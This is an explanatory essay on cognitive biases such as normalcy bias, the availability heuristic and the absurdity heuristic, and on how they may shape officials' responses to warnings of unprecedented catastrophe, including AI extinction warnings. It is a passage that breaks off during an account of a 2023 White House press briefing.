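# Cognitive biases in how officials respond to warnings of unprecedented catastrophe

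## The claim that bias explains why warnings are ignored

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta had, as *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that day. Few of the leading signatories held public office. The exceptions included Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

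The statement is an AI extinction warning, meaning a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. It is a recent case of an older problem, in which experts warn officials (elected politicians, ministers, civil servants and their staff) of a disaster that has no precedent, and the officials do little. One common explanation is psychological. In its popular form, as in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), people rely on feelings and memories to judge danger, and nobody has a memory of the end of the world. Officials who set a warning aside may be right to do so. They *discount* it only if they give it less weight in belief, speech or action than the evidence for it supports.

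Both explanations for a cool reception appeared on the first day. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director Dan Hendrycks compared AI with pandemics, which he said the public had not been thinking about before Covid-19. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. If a company gains when its product seems immensely powerful, even an unbiased reader has some reason to discount what its chief executive says about that power.

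### Judging what has never happened

An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster of a kind or size that has never happened, so officials cannot estimate its frequency from past cases. For ordinary dangers, they can use past cases to find a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable circumstances. If a river has flooded a town in five of the last hundred springs, the base rate is 5 per cent a year, and the mayor can start from that figure and adjust it for a new dam or a wet winter.

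The mayor's method provides little information when the count is zero. If a disaster has a probability *p* of striking in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that *n* years pass without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, a century without the disaster has a probability of about 37 per cent. A hundred uneventful years would therefore be unsurprising, even though the same risk gives roughly even odds of disaster within seventy years. The record is even less informative for a new technology, because the years before anyone built it hardly count as trials. For human extinction, anyone alive to check the record will always find a count of zero. Nathan and Hyams (2021) make the related point in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* that people who estimate probability by counting past outcomes will tend to give too little weight to outcomes in which humanity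 no longer exists.

*Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes catastrophes as rare and "fat-tailed", which means that the worst event can be far larger than any before it. The largest disaster on record is therefore a poor guide to the largest possible one. Officials are left with indirect evidence from causal models, analogies, small-scale experiments and the judgement of specialists. Any of these can provide good evidence, but officials can rarely check it against a record of past successes and failures, as they can with a weather forecaster's predictions.

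### Heuristics, biases and the standard of correct judgement

A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that usually works but fails in predictable ways. The most relevant one here is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people chose the first because words are easier to recall by their opening letter, but more words have R as their third letter.

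A bias is an error of judgement that goes in the same direction across people or occasions, measured against a stated standard. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. The researchers could call this an error because they had mortality statistics. No such statistics exist for events that have never occurred, so there is no equally simple way to show that someone has underrated one.

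Judgments can be partly tested without frequencies, by checking whether they are consistent. For example, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts at a forecasting congress for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the probability of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. Something went wrong in these judgments, whatever Soviet intentions were. Such tests can show that people reason badly about unprecedented events, but not how probable the events are or whether a particular person's estimate is too low.

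Even where the numbers are known, researchers disagree about what counts as a bias. People fear an event that kills 100 people at once more than one that kills 10 a year for ten years, and psychologists often call this a bias because the total deaths are equal. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* offers another explanation, based on cumulative losses to the population over time. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, has also been called a bias, but *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* suggests that it may be sensible for creatures that face repeated risks, some of them ruinous.

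Bias can also lead people to overestimate risks. The review *High impact low probability events* finds that people often neglect rare disasters before they happen, then overestimate the risk of similar ones while vivid images are fresh in mind. Officials do this too, if *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* is right that they overreact extremely to terrorism. Anyone who explains neglect by bias therefore has to specify when officials underestimate risk. The usual answer is that they underestimate the risk of a type of disaster until the first one they can see.

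### Where a warning can fail

A warning can fail to lead to action at four points, and psychology matters more at some than at others. From outside, the resulting inaction looks much the same whatever its cause.

Officials may never hear a warning, in which case they had nothing to misjudge and the failure lies with the person who withheld it. *Crying wolf*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, reports that people hold back warnings because they expect to look alarmist if the risk does not materialise. Local policymakers and AI researchers were among those who did this, and the reluctance was stronger when the risk was speculative. The 2023 statement was partly an attempt to overcome this reluctance, since its preamble described severe risks from AI as hard to raise.

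Officials may hear the warning and not believe it. Expectation and ridicule would do harm at this stage. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how warnings also have less effect on people who have already run a rare risk and come through safely. Disbelief can also be reasonable if the evidence is poor.

Officials may also believe a warning but rank it below matters that seem more urgent or more certain. They might do this because they respond too weakly to the number of lives at stake, or because they reasonably judge that the money would do more good elsewhere.

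Finally, officials may rank the danger high and still not act, because they lack the authority, the votes or the time, or because they are rewarded for doing something else. Nathan and Hyams cite research on climate policy in which well-meaning senior decision-makers struggled to change much while keeping their jobs, a problem that better reasoning about probability would not have solved.

The nearest scheme in the management literature comes from Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman who, as summarised by West in *Best In Brief*, say that preventing a foreseeable disaster takes recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman, a Harvard professor, was asked whether people fail to notice or notice and fail to act. He replied that the truth is often somewhere in between, because busy people who half-see bad news choose not to learn more.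 It is therefore risky to infer which step failed from the outcome alone. Finding out requires evidence of what the officials knew, what they said and how they ranked their priorities.

### Yudkowsky's and Wiener's accounts

Two works state the psychological explanation most fully. The earlier is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky takes findings from general psychology and considers how each would affect someone's thinking about the destruction of humanity.

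Yudkowsky's argument about belief starts from the availability heuristic. Studies of flood plains found that residents worry only about floods up to the size of the worst one they remember, although smaller floods should suggest that larger ones are possible. He infers that people will tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, which nobody has experienced. Disconfirmation bias then helps keep that estimate low, because people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Politically knowledgeable people do this more because they can think of more objections. Feelings about a technology also distort judgement. In experiments, people who were told that a technology had large benefits judged its risks to be smaller, although the information had no bearing on risk.

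His evidence suggests that expertise offers little protection. Researchers asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and to give a range with a 50% chance of including that height. None of their ranges included it.

The chapter also discusses why people fail to act, citing an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke seeped under the door of a room. Subjects who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time. When three unsuspecting subjects were in the room, someone reported it 38 per cent of the time, and a subject placed with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10 per cent of the time. Each person looks to the others to learn whether there is an emergency, and sees calm faces. Yudkowsky thinks that asking "why aren't more people doing something about it?" can be an example of this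 effect. The experiment does not show that governments watch one another in the same way, though they might.

Yudkowsky ends with a warning that people who borrow his explanation tend to leave out. He says any true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will resemble some psychological error, so a critic should first refute the opponent's factual errors. "If there are no factual errors," he asks, "then what matters the psychology?" He also concedes that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed when he wrote. Some has appeared since, including *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, which examines how bad laypeople think extinction would be. Its introduction says no earlier study had done this. Yudkowsky said the experimental results he cited were robust, but *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a 2018 draft, chose its biases from those that had replicated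 because many bias experiments had not. The draft concerns the judgement of AI developers, the experiments Yudkowsky cited mostly tested students and members of the public, and neither work tests officials.

The second account comes from Jonathan Wiener, a Duke University law professor who worked on environmental policy in the White House under the first President Bush and Clinton. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener 2016) plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it and together ruin it. Societies can learn to escape that tragedy because they see it happen, but with a rare catastrophe, an "uncommons" risk, they get no such lessons. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of his later Cambridge lecture, which has the same title, lists three sources of neglect: the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

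Unavailability is the availability heuristic at work when no example comes to mind, so the risk seems negligible. Mass numbing is the dulling of feeling as the number of victims grows. Underdeterrence is a concept from law and economics. The threat of paying damages restrains people less when the damage would exceed everything they own, and not at all when no court would survive to award damages. Underdeterrence need not involve any misjudgement, and Lipsitch (2016) notes more generally that there are rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as smaller than they are. Wiener's explanation is therefore only partly psychological, and a government could rid its officials of every bias and still give catastrophe too little weight.

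Wiener also makes the testable prediction that the public will worry less than experts about uncommons risks, although it usually worries more than they do about familiar, frightening dangers. If he is right, an official who relies on public concern to judge uncommons risks would be following the wrong group. But precautions against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another, so he does not conclude that officials should act on every expert warning.

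### The argument in four premises

Neither author sets out the whole case against officials who dismiss AI extinction warnings. It can be put together as follows.

Premise 1: People misjudge unprecedented catastrophes, and in known directions.

Premise 2: Officials do so too, and their institutions do not correct the error.

Premise 3: This led officials to neglect warnings in the past.

Premise 4: Officials' dismissal of AI extinction warnings has the same source, and does not rest on good reasons.

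Experiments can test Premise 1 if their results replicate and they have an explicit standard for what counts as an error. The most useful experiments would concern events outside the subjects' experience and would show that people underestimate the risk of such events before one first occurs. Finding only that people misjudge the risk would not show whether they worry too little or too much.

Evidence for Premise 2 has to come from officials, either by running the same experiments with politicians and civil servants or by closely studying how they reach decisions. It also has to cover the advisers, models and review procedures around them, which might filter out an individual's error or make it worse, as the presence of others did in the smoky-room experiment. Interviews help answer a different question, which is where warnings fail. Nathan and Hyams spoke to 16 people in and around government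 in late 2019 and 2020 and found widespread doubt that existing policies were adequate. A UN policy lead on health security, who had heard the warning about pandemics and believed it, said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

Premise 3 is a question for historians, and the main risk in judging it is hindsight. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had not hired a watchman for a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those told that a flood had followed, 57 per cent thought it so likely that the city was negligent, and the figure was almost the same in a third group told to beware of hindsight. A fair test of a neglected warning therefore uses only what officials could have known at the time. It also counts equally credible warnings of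 disasters that never happened, because officials would have had to pay to act on those too. And it needs some evidence of the bias itself, in minutes, letters or speeches, since officials may fail to act on a warning because they lack money.

Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. If true, they would make bias a more likely explanation of any given dismissal, but an official prone to error can still be right about a particular claim. Assessing premise 4 requires the record of officials' own reasons, from 2023 to the reaction in Congress in September 2026, and a judgement of whether those reasons were good at the time. That judgement requires an estimate of how much weight the warnings deserved, which depends on facts about AI and about the people giving the warnings, whom some critics consider the biased party. It would also help to know what changes officials' minds. Revising their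 views when the technical evidence changes would be some evidence that they are responding to reasons. Bias would be more plausible if arguments did not move them but a single vivid incident did, although an incident can also be evidence.

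## Normalcy bias, or expecting the past to continue

Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect things to go on as they have, and therefore to underrate or explain away signs of a disaster. Disaster researchers introduced the term to explain why people react slowly to hurricane warnings, fire alarms and evacuation orders. Thomas Drabek, an American sociologist who compiled the field's findings in 1986, identified disbelief as the usual first response to a warning. In Japan, the term seems to have spread from about 1990 through the work of Osamu Hiroi, a professor at the University of Tokyo, according to Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information").

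Most of this research concerns people in physical danger who have minutes or days to decide. Officials warned about a future pandemic or a new technology usually have years, and they are in no immediate danger. Extending the idea of normalcy bias to them requires separate evidence.

### Similar-looking errors, and one that is no error

Suppose an engineer tells a mayor that the dam above the town could fail, and the mayor does nothing. He may have normalcy bias and think the dam will hold because it always has. If he has optimism bias, he accepts that dams fail but expects his own town to escape. If he has status quo bias, he may judge the risk correctly and still refuse to lower the reservoir because he prefers to leave things as they are. He has clearly reasoned well only if he relied on base rates, which means he looked up how often dams of this design fail, found a figure of perhaps one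 in ten thousand a year, and worried as much as that figure warrants.

Psychologists have tests for two of these errors. In 1980, Neil Weinstein tested for optimism bias by asking college students to compare their chances of various misfortunes with their classmates' chances. On average they rated their own as lower, which cannot be true of the whole group. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested for status quo bias by offering people the same options while changing which one they described as the existing arrangement. People chose an option more often when it had that label. Normalcy bias has no standard test of this kind, and the definitions of these errors overlap. Osanai defines normalcy bias as the belief that one will be all right even if a disaster comes, which is optimism bias. Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher quoted in *How to Get Out Alive* (Ripley, 2005),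 gives an explanation close to an appeal to base rates, that most people never experience a disaster and so disbelief is the "most reasonable reaction".

Personal optimism bias, the belief that one will be the exception, does little to explain why an official would set aside a warning of human extinction, since everyone would die. The official must either doubt that the event will happen or prefer not to act on the warning.

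### Flood plains and levees

The best evidence that people treat past experience as a limit comes from flood-plain research. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates published a study based on interviews with people who lived or ran businesses on American flood plains. Yudkowsky quotes his conclusion that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". Kates called them "managers", but he meant whoever was in charge of a house or a shop, and few of them would have been public officials.

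Hydrologists use the frequency of small floods to estimate the frequency of larger, rarer ones. By that standard, Kates's subjects made an error when they treated the largest of the small floods they had seen as the upper limit.

People also decline flood insurance even when the price is far below the expected loss, as Yudkowsky notes. That fits Kates's account, although some may be counting on government relief.

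Ian Burton, Kates and Gilbert White described a related problem in 1978. Dams and levees make floods less frequent, so people feel safe and build on the protected land, and the rare flood that gets through does far more damage. According to Yudkowsky's summary, average yearly damage rises. For example, a hypothetical town that floods every five years at a cost of $10 million loses an average of $2 million a year. If a levee reduces the floods to one every fifty years, but new houses behind it raise the cost of each flood to $150 million, the average loss rises to $3 million a year.

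Higher losses do not by themselves prove that anyone misjudged the risk. If the land behind the levee is worth more than the extra million a year in losses, building there was sensible. To show bias, a researcher has to establish that residents have a false sense of security, which requires asking them what they expect.

These studies only partly support the psychological explanation, because they show people underrating a larger event of a familiar kind. Residents can picture a flood twice as high as the last one by comparing the two, but they have no such comparison for a wholly new kind of disaster, so a person who ignores one has not necessarily made Kates's mistake. The closest parallel in public policy is planning for one known version of a threat as if it were the only one, as when governments prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

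Formal models do not reliably prevent this bias. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics, used a model built on market history that gave the conditions of 1998 a negligible probability. That year the fund began losing $100 million a day. Its founders later called the conditions a "10-sigma event", or ten standard deviations from the average. Under the usual bell curve, a day like that would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

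### Checking before leaving

Disaster researchers who asked people what they did between hearing a warning and acting on it found that most look for confirmation first, a behaviour called "milling". Ripley cites a 2001 study by Drabek in which most people told to leave ahead of a hurricane or flood consulted four or more sources before deciding. In *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (1973), a review of field studies, Dynes and Quarantelli found that people check mainly with relatives, friends and neighbours. In one flood, only 9 per cent of households tried to check with officials. Families tended to leave or stay according to what others did. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, 55 per cent of the population stayed in their own areas despite four days of warning.

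The largest body of evidence on delay comes from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. NIST (2005), the American standards agency that investigated the collapse, collected over 1,000 new interviews with survivors. According to its early figures, reported by Ripley, survivors waited six minutes on average before going downstairs, and some waited half an hour. At least 70 per cent talked to other people first, and about 1,000 shut down their computers. In a separate survey with 1,444 responses, published in Newsday's *What delayed people from leaving the Twin Towers*, 40 per cent said gathering personal items had delayed them, and 33 per cent said the same of looking for a friend or co-worker.

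Some of this delay was denial. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor, told Ripley that when the building lurched she wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. But delay alone doesn't establish normalcy bias, which is about what people believe. Someone who stops to find a colleague may fully understand the danger. Some of those who stayed in the second tower were following instructions, and Ripley points out that staying put might have been the right thing to do in other skyscraper fires. The surveys also exclude everyone who waited too long to get out.

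Osanai reports that only 1 to 2 per cent of people in Japan evacuated after landslide warnings over a period of about five years, and attributes this partly to normalcy bias. Whether the rest were wrong to stay depends on how often a landslide followed. Staying at home may be reasonable if one warning in a thousand is followed by a landslide that hits a given house, but it is reckless if the rate is one in ten.

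Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, goes further and argues that the bias is weak while people are facing an alert and takes shape mostly afterwards, when they and others try to make sense of what happened. That would make normalcy bias partly a product of hindsight. His argument is a good reason to distrust accounts of denial collected after a disaster, but it does not apply to Kates's interviews, which asked people about floods still to come.

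### The claim that 70 or 80 per cent of people show it

Popular writing often gives a figure for how common normalcy bias is. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, says that about 80 per cent of people show symptoms of it during disasters and that the same thing is happening with AI. The page draws on io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a 2013 article that puts the figure at about 70 per cent and names no study for it.

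The io9 article lists Time magazine, which published Ripley's article, among its sources. Ripley divides people caught in disasters into a calm group of 10 to 15 per cent, a hysterical group of 15 per cent or less, and a "vast majority" who do very little. That leaves 70 per cent of people in the majority if both smaller groups are 15 per cent, and 80 per cent if both are 10 per cent. The famous figure therefore probably comes from subtraction, and nobody seems to have measured it as the share of people with normalcy bias.

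It also describes people whose minds go blank during a disaster, such as a fire on an aircraft, which is different from judging the disaster unlikely. Ripley calls the majority "stunned and bewildered", a phrase she takes from a 2004 article by the British psychologist John Leach. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst had already estimated in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951) that most victims were stunned in this way. Leach writes about what happens to thinking at the moment of impact. In one experiment described in his *Survival psychology* (2011), parachutists had less working memory shortly before a jump than on a day when they did not jump, and experienced jumpers were affected as much as novices.

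Even as an estimate of how many people freeze, 70 per cent looks far too high. Dynes and Quarantelli cite a probability-sample survey of a disaster area in which at most 14 per cent of respondents showed early signs of the stunned state. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, put the share who freeze at about 15 per cent and treat general helplessness as a "disaster myth". In interviews with 125 European survivors, summarised in *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*, about half said they had acted calmly and rationally, though they were speaking four years after the event on average and may have overstated how calm they were. The 70 to 80 per cent figure should be dropped, and even if it were right, it would not be evidence of how officials respond to a report.

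### Near misses taken as proof of safety

Better-controlled studies have examined how people learn from near misses. In an experiment published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described a project manager who had skipped checks, under time pressure, before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. Every participant read about the same decisions, followed by one of three endings: the mission went smoothly, a design flaw caused trouble but the craft survived because it happened to be well aligned with the sun, or the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much higher than after the failure. They included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so the result does not depend on inexperience.

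Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had survived similar weather chose to drive on more often, although everyone was told the same chance of damage.

Surviving a danger provides some information, since it might mean that the equipment is stronger than anyone thought. But participants in the spacecraft study were wrong to credit the manager, because they knew that luck had saved the mission. In later experiments on hurricanes by the same researchers and Matthew Cronin, people relaxed when they learned that a house had come through past storms unharmed, but became more careful when a near miss left visible signs of how bad it could have been. This suggests that the same event can reassure officials or alarm them, depending on which part of it they notice, which applies to the AI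 incidents of 2026 as well as to storms.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the standard example outside the laboratory. Earlier flights had returned with damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, and NASA managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 the seals failed and seven astronauts died. Yudkowsky cautions against easy blame. To prevent the accident, he says, NASA would have had to attend to every warning sign that looked as serious as the O-ring damage, and people easily forget how much effort that would have taken once they know which sign mattered.

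### Initial occurrence syndrome

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former officials of the US National Security Council, apply these ideas to government in *Warnings* (2017). Their term "initial occurrence syndrome" refers to the tendency to dismiss a warning because the event has never happened before. In their account, decision-makers treat the lack of a precedent as evidence against the warning.

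The book opens with experts whose warnings were neglected but proved correct. They include a hurricane researcher who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans, an investigator who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, who warned that a great tsunami could strike the coast at Fukushima. Clarke and Eddy use these cases to list the features that such warnings tend to share. They then apply the list to people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Yudkowsky, who warned about AI.

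Choosing cases this way makes the conclusion hard to test. If officials ignored a thousand warnings in the same period and seven came true, those seven would look the same in the book, yet ignoring warnings would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. The features Clarke and Eddy list might be equally common among experts who were wrong. Finding out would require a sample of warnings chosen without knowing which came true.

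Several of the disasters also had precedents. Investors had lost money to Ponzi schemes long before Madoff, and hurricanes had flooded New Orleans before 2005. Okamura's warning was based on sand deposits left by a tsunami in 869, which was outside living memory and the records that the power company's planners preferred. The planners used too short a record, which is an easier problem to fix than having no record.

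### What a quiet record can show

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives a rough answer to how much reassurance a quiet record should provide. The rule assumes that the disaster has the same probability *p* every year, that the years are independent, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before looking at the record. After *n* quiet years, it weights each value by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing such a record if that value were true. The average of *p* under these weights, 1/(*n* + 2), is the estimated chance of a first event in the coming year.

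The nuclear age has lasted about 80 years without a nuclear exchange between two states, so under the rule, the chance of a first one next year is 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. ChatGPT and its rivals have been in wide use for about four years, so the chance that such systems will cause a disaster next year of a kind they have not yet caused is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The table also shows how likely each record would be if the true risk were low or high.

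| | After 4 quiet years | After 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's estimate for next year | 17% | 1.2% |
| Chance of this record if the risk is 1% a year | 96% | 45% |
| Chance of this record if the risk is 10% a year | 66% | 0.02% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe almost rule out a constant risk of 10 per cent a year. Four such years are only weak evidence against it, because they are only about one and a half times as likely if the annual risk is very low as if it is 10 per cent. An official who says that a four-year-old technology has not yet caused a catastrophe is therefore offering very weak evidence that it is safe. Even 80 years without a catastrophe give only about even odds that the next 80 will pass without one.

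Treating the 17 per cent as a finding of danger would be just as wrong. Most of that figure comes from the starting assumption, under which the chance of disaster in the first year is one half. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to extreme values of *p*, lowers the two estimates to 10 and 0.6 per cent. Laplace's rule also gives 17 per cent to every imaginable disaster from the same technology, however far-fetched, and they cannot all be that likely. When the record is short, a sound estimate depends almost entirely on what else is known about how the disaster would happen.

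Laplace's rule fails when the cause is changing. If a technology's yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year as it becomes more powerful, the first four years will almost certainly pass without one. Laplace's estimate falls with each quiet year while the true risk climbs. After eight quiet years, the estimate for the ninth is 10 per cent, but the true risk is about 26 per cent. Similarly, the potential cost of a flood grows during quiet years as people build behind levees.

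Nobody would be left to record humanity's extinction, which makes past survival hard to interpret. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, humanity would be very unlikely to survive 80 years, but any survivors would see the same record without an extinction as people who had faced no risk. Some philosophers conclude that survival is weak evidence about the danger. Others reply that survival was still less likely under the higher risk, and so counts as evidence against it. The dispute also affects how to interpret failed predictions of extinction. PauseAI acknowledges that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, which is a fair reason to doubt the next prediction. But anyone able to hear a prediction of extinction will find that all the earlier ones failed.

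Disasters that left survivors are less affected by this problem. Yudkowsky mentions the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, around 73,000 BCE, which by one reading of the genetic evidence reduced humanity to a few thousand people. Later researchers have questioned whether it did so much harm. The example still shows that the relevant past can be far longer than written history.

### When the past is a good guide

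Expecting the past to continue is usually sound. An official who discounts a prediction that an ordinary airliner will crash tomorrow can rely on the record of millions of flights under much the same conditions, including those that crashed. Even when an event has no precedent in living memory, other evidence may show how likely it is. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth from craters and from counts of objects in orbit, although no such impact has destroyed a city.

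The inference goes wrong when people treat the worst event so far as the worst possible, or count a lucky escape as a success. It also goes wrong when the record is too short to reveal the risk, or when the conditions that kept past years quiet have changed. Both of these last problems apply to AI, because the systems are new and each generation is more capable than the one before. A quiet record is therefore a poor reason to reject warnings about AI, although this doesn't show that the warnings are correct. An official who rejects them needs a different reason, such as a flaw in the argument for how the disaster would happen.

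## The absurdity heuristic, or rejecting what sounds ridiculous

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it sounds bizarre. It can lead officials to reject a warning even when they can find no flaw in it. For example, they may dismiss the claim that software could kill everyone on Earth simply because it sounds like the plot of a film.

Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic in blog posts in September 2007, mainly *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. He introduced it tentatively, writing "if there is an absurdity heuristic", and ran no experiment. His proposal has less evidence behind it than the near-miss effect or the availability heuristic, which psychologists have measured.

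### The nearest measured effects

Yudkowsky thought the heuristic might be the opposite of representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky showed people short descriptions of men, supposedly drawn from a file of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that the file held 70 engineers and another that it held 30. Both groups gave almost the same odds that a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles was an engineer, because he seemed like one. With the absurdity heuristic, a poor fit would make an outcome seem improbable, as when a program that kills its makers doesn't match most people's picture of software.

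Rejecting a warning is more like belief bias, which means judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises they were to take as true. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some cigarettes are not addictive. This conclusion follows from the premises but is hard to believe.

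| Share of arguments accepted | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Participants made an error because they had been told to take the premises as given, but an official has no such instructions. If a valid argument leads to an incredible conclusion, it is sensible to suspect one of the premises, and a critic can fairly ask which one. It is more worrying that participants accepted most of the invalid arguments for things they already believed. An official with the same weakness would too easily accept a poor argument that AI is safe.

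### Why the rule usually works

Most claims that sound absurd are false. *Absurdity heuristic*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, describes rejecting such claims as usually very useful for detecting nonsense. A commenter on the main post recalled Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. A ministry that investigated every letter about perpetual motion would have little time for other work, and the many failed predictions of doom give officials more reason to dismiss new ones quickly.

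Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the absurdity heuristic misleads. In the first, people know an underlying law that should override appearances, as when a calculation shows that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for selling shares on the "absurd" promise of sending a human voice across the Atlantic, and engineers did so two years later. In the second, abstract evidence, such as a set of medical studies, contradicts a rule of thumb. In the third, the surface pattern itself changes, which he thinks is usually the case for forecasts fifty years ahead.

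His last case fits AI best. The first case requires a theory as reliable as the physics of balloons, and nobody has one for the behaviour of machines more capable than people. If appearances are a poor guide to the technology of 2070, a warning's strangeness is weak evidence against it, but the warning still needs evidence in its favour.

Yudkowsky also claims that over the past few centuries people would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out the absurd. Commenters replied that he had looked only at strange things that happened and left out the strange predictions that failed. Whether he is right depends on how firmly people dismiss a claim. Suppose ten forecasts sound absurd and one comes true. Someone who gave each a 1 per cent chance would have assigned those ten results a probability of 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9 per cent. Someone who answered "I don't know"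 and gave each a 50 per cent chance would have assigned them 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The sceptic therefore did about nine times better. But someone who gave each forecast a one-in-a-million chance would have done about a thousand times worse than the person who answered "I don't know".

An official can doubt a bizarre warning without much risk of serious error, as long as the doubt stops short of certainty. A warning of a catastrophe that would kill billions deserves some of the government's time if the probability is 1 per cent, but not if it is one in a million. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a man who finds the idea of monkeys turning into humans so absurd that he refuses to think about evolution any further. Refusing to think about it would be a mistake even if evolution were false.

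Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to absurdity when it might be a sign of cheating. A stranger who claims to have seen a little blue man is odd, but one who wants your wallet so that the blue man can bring you gold is probably a thief. Warnings of catastrophe usually come with a request for money or new laws, so officials may be especially quick to suspect they are being cheated.

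### Disbelief and embarrassment

An official may laugh off a warning because he finds it incredible, or because he fears looking foolish even though he thinks it may be true. Better evidence might persuade the sceptic, but the embarrassed official already has enough evidence and would be more affected by seeing respected people give the same warning in public. The 2023 statement on AI was partly intended to show such public support.

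Embarrassment can silence a whole group through pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their worries because everyone else seems calm, and their own apparent calm then reassures the others. In 1987 the psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave groups of students an almost incomprehensible article and invited them to ask for help, but nobody did. The students blamed their own silence on embarrassment but tended to assume that the others had understood the article better than they had. The calm faces in the smoky-room experiment may have misled people in a similar way.

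To find pluralistic ignorance in a legislature, a researcher would need to ask each member confidentially how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If most members said they were much more worried than they thought their colleagues were, they would be misreading one another. Remarks in private briefings give some idea of how worried members are. Public remarks are much harder to interpret, as two well-known exchanges from 2023 illustrate.

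### The White House briefing and the Senate hearing

On 30 March 2023 the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter on the risks of AI. According to the White House transcript, she answered seriously that the administration had issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and had a "comprehensive process" underway. Doocy then quoted an expert, Yudkowsky, who had just claimed in Time magazine that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good".

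The room laughed, then Jean-Pierre laughed and remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She mentioned the comprehensive process again, and a little later said, "We are taking this very seriously." At the end she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

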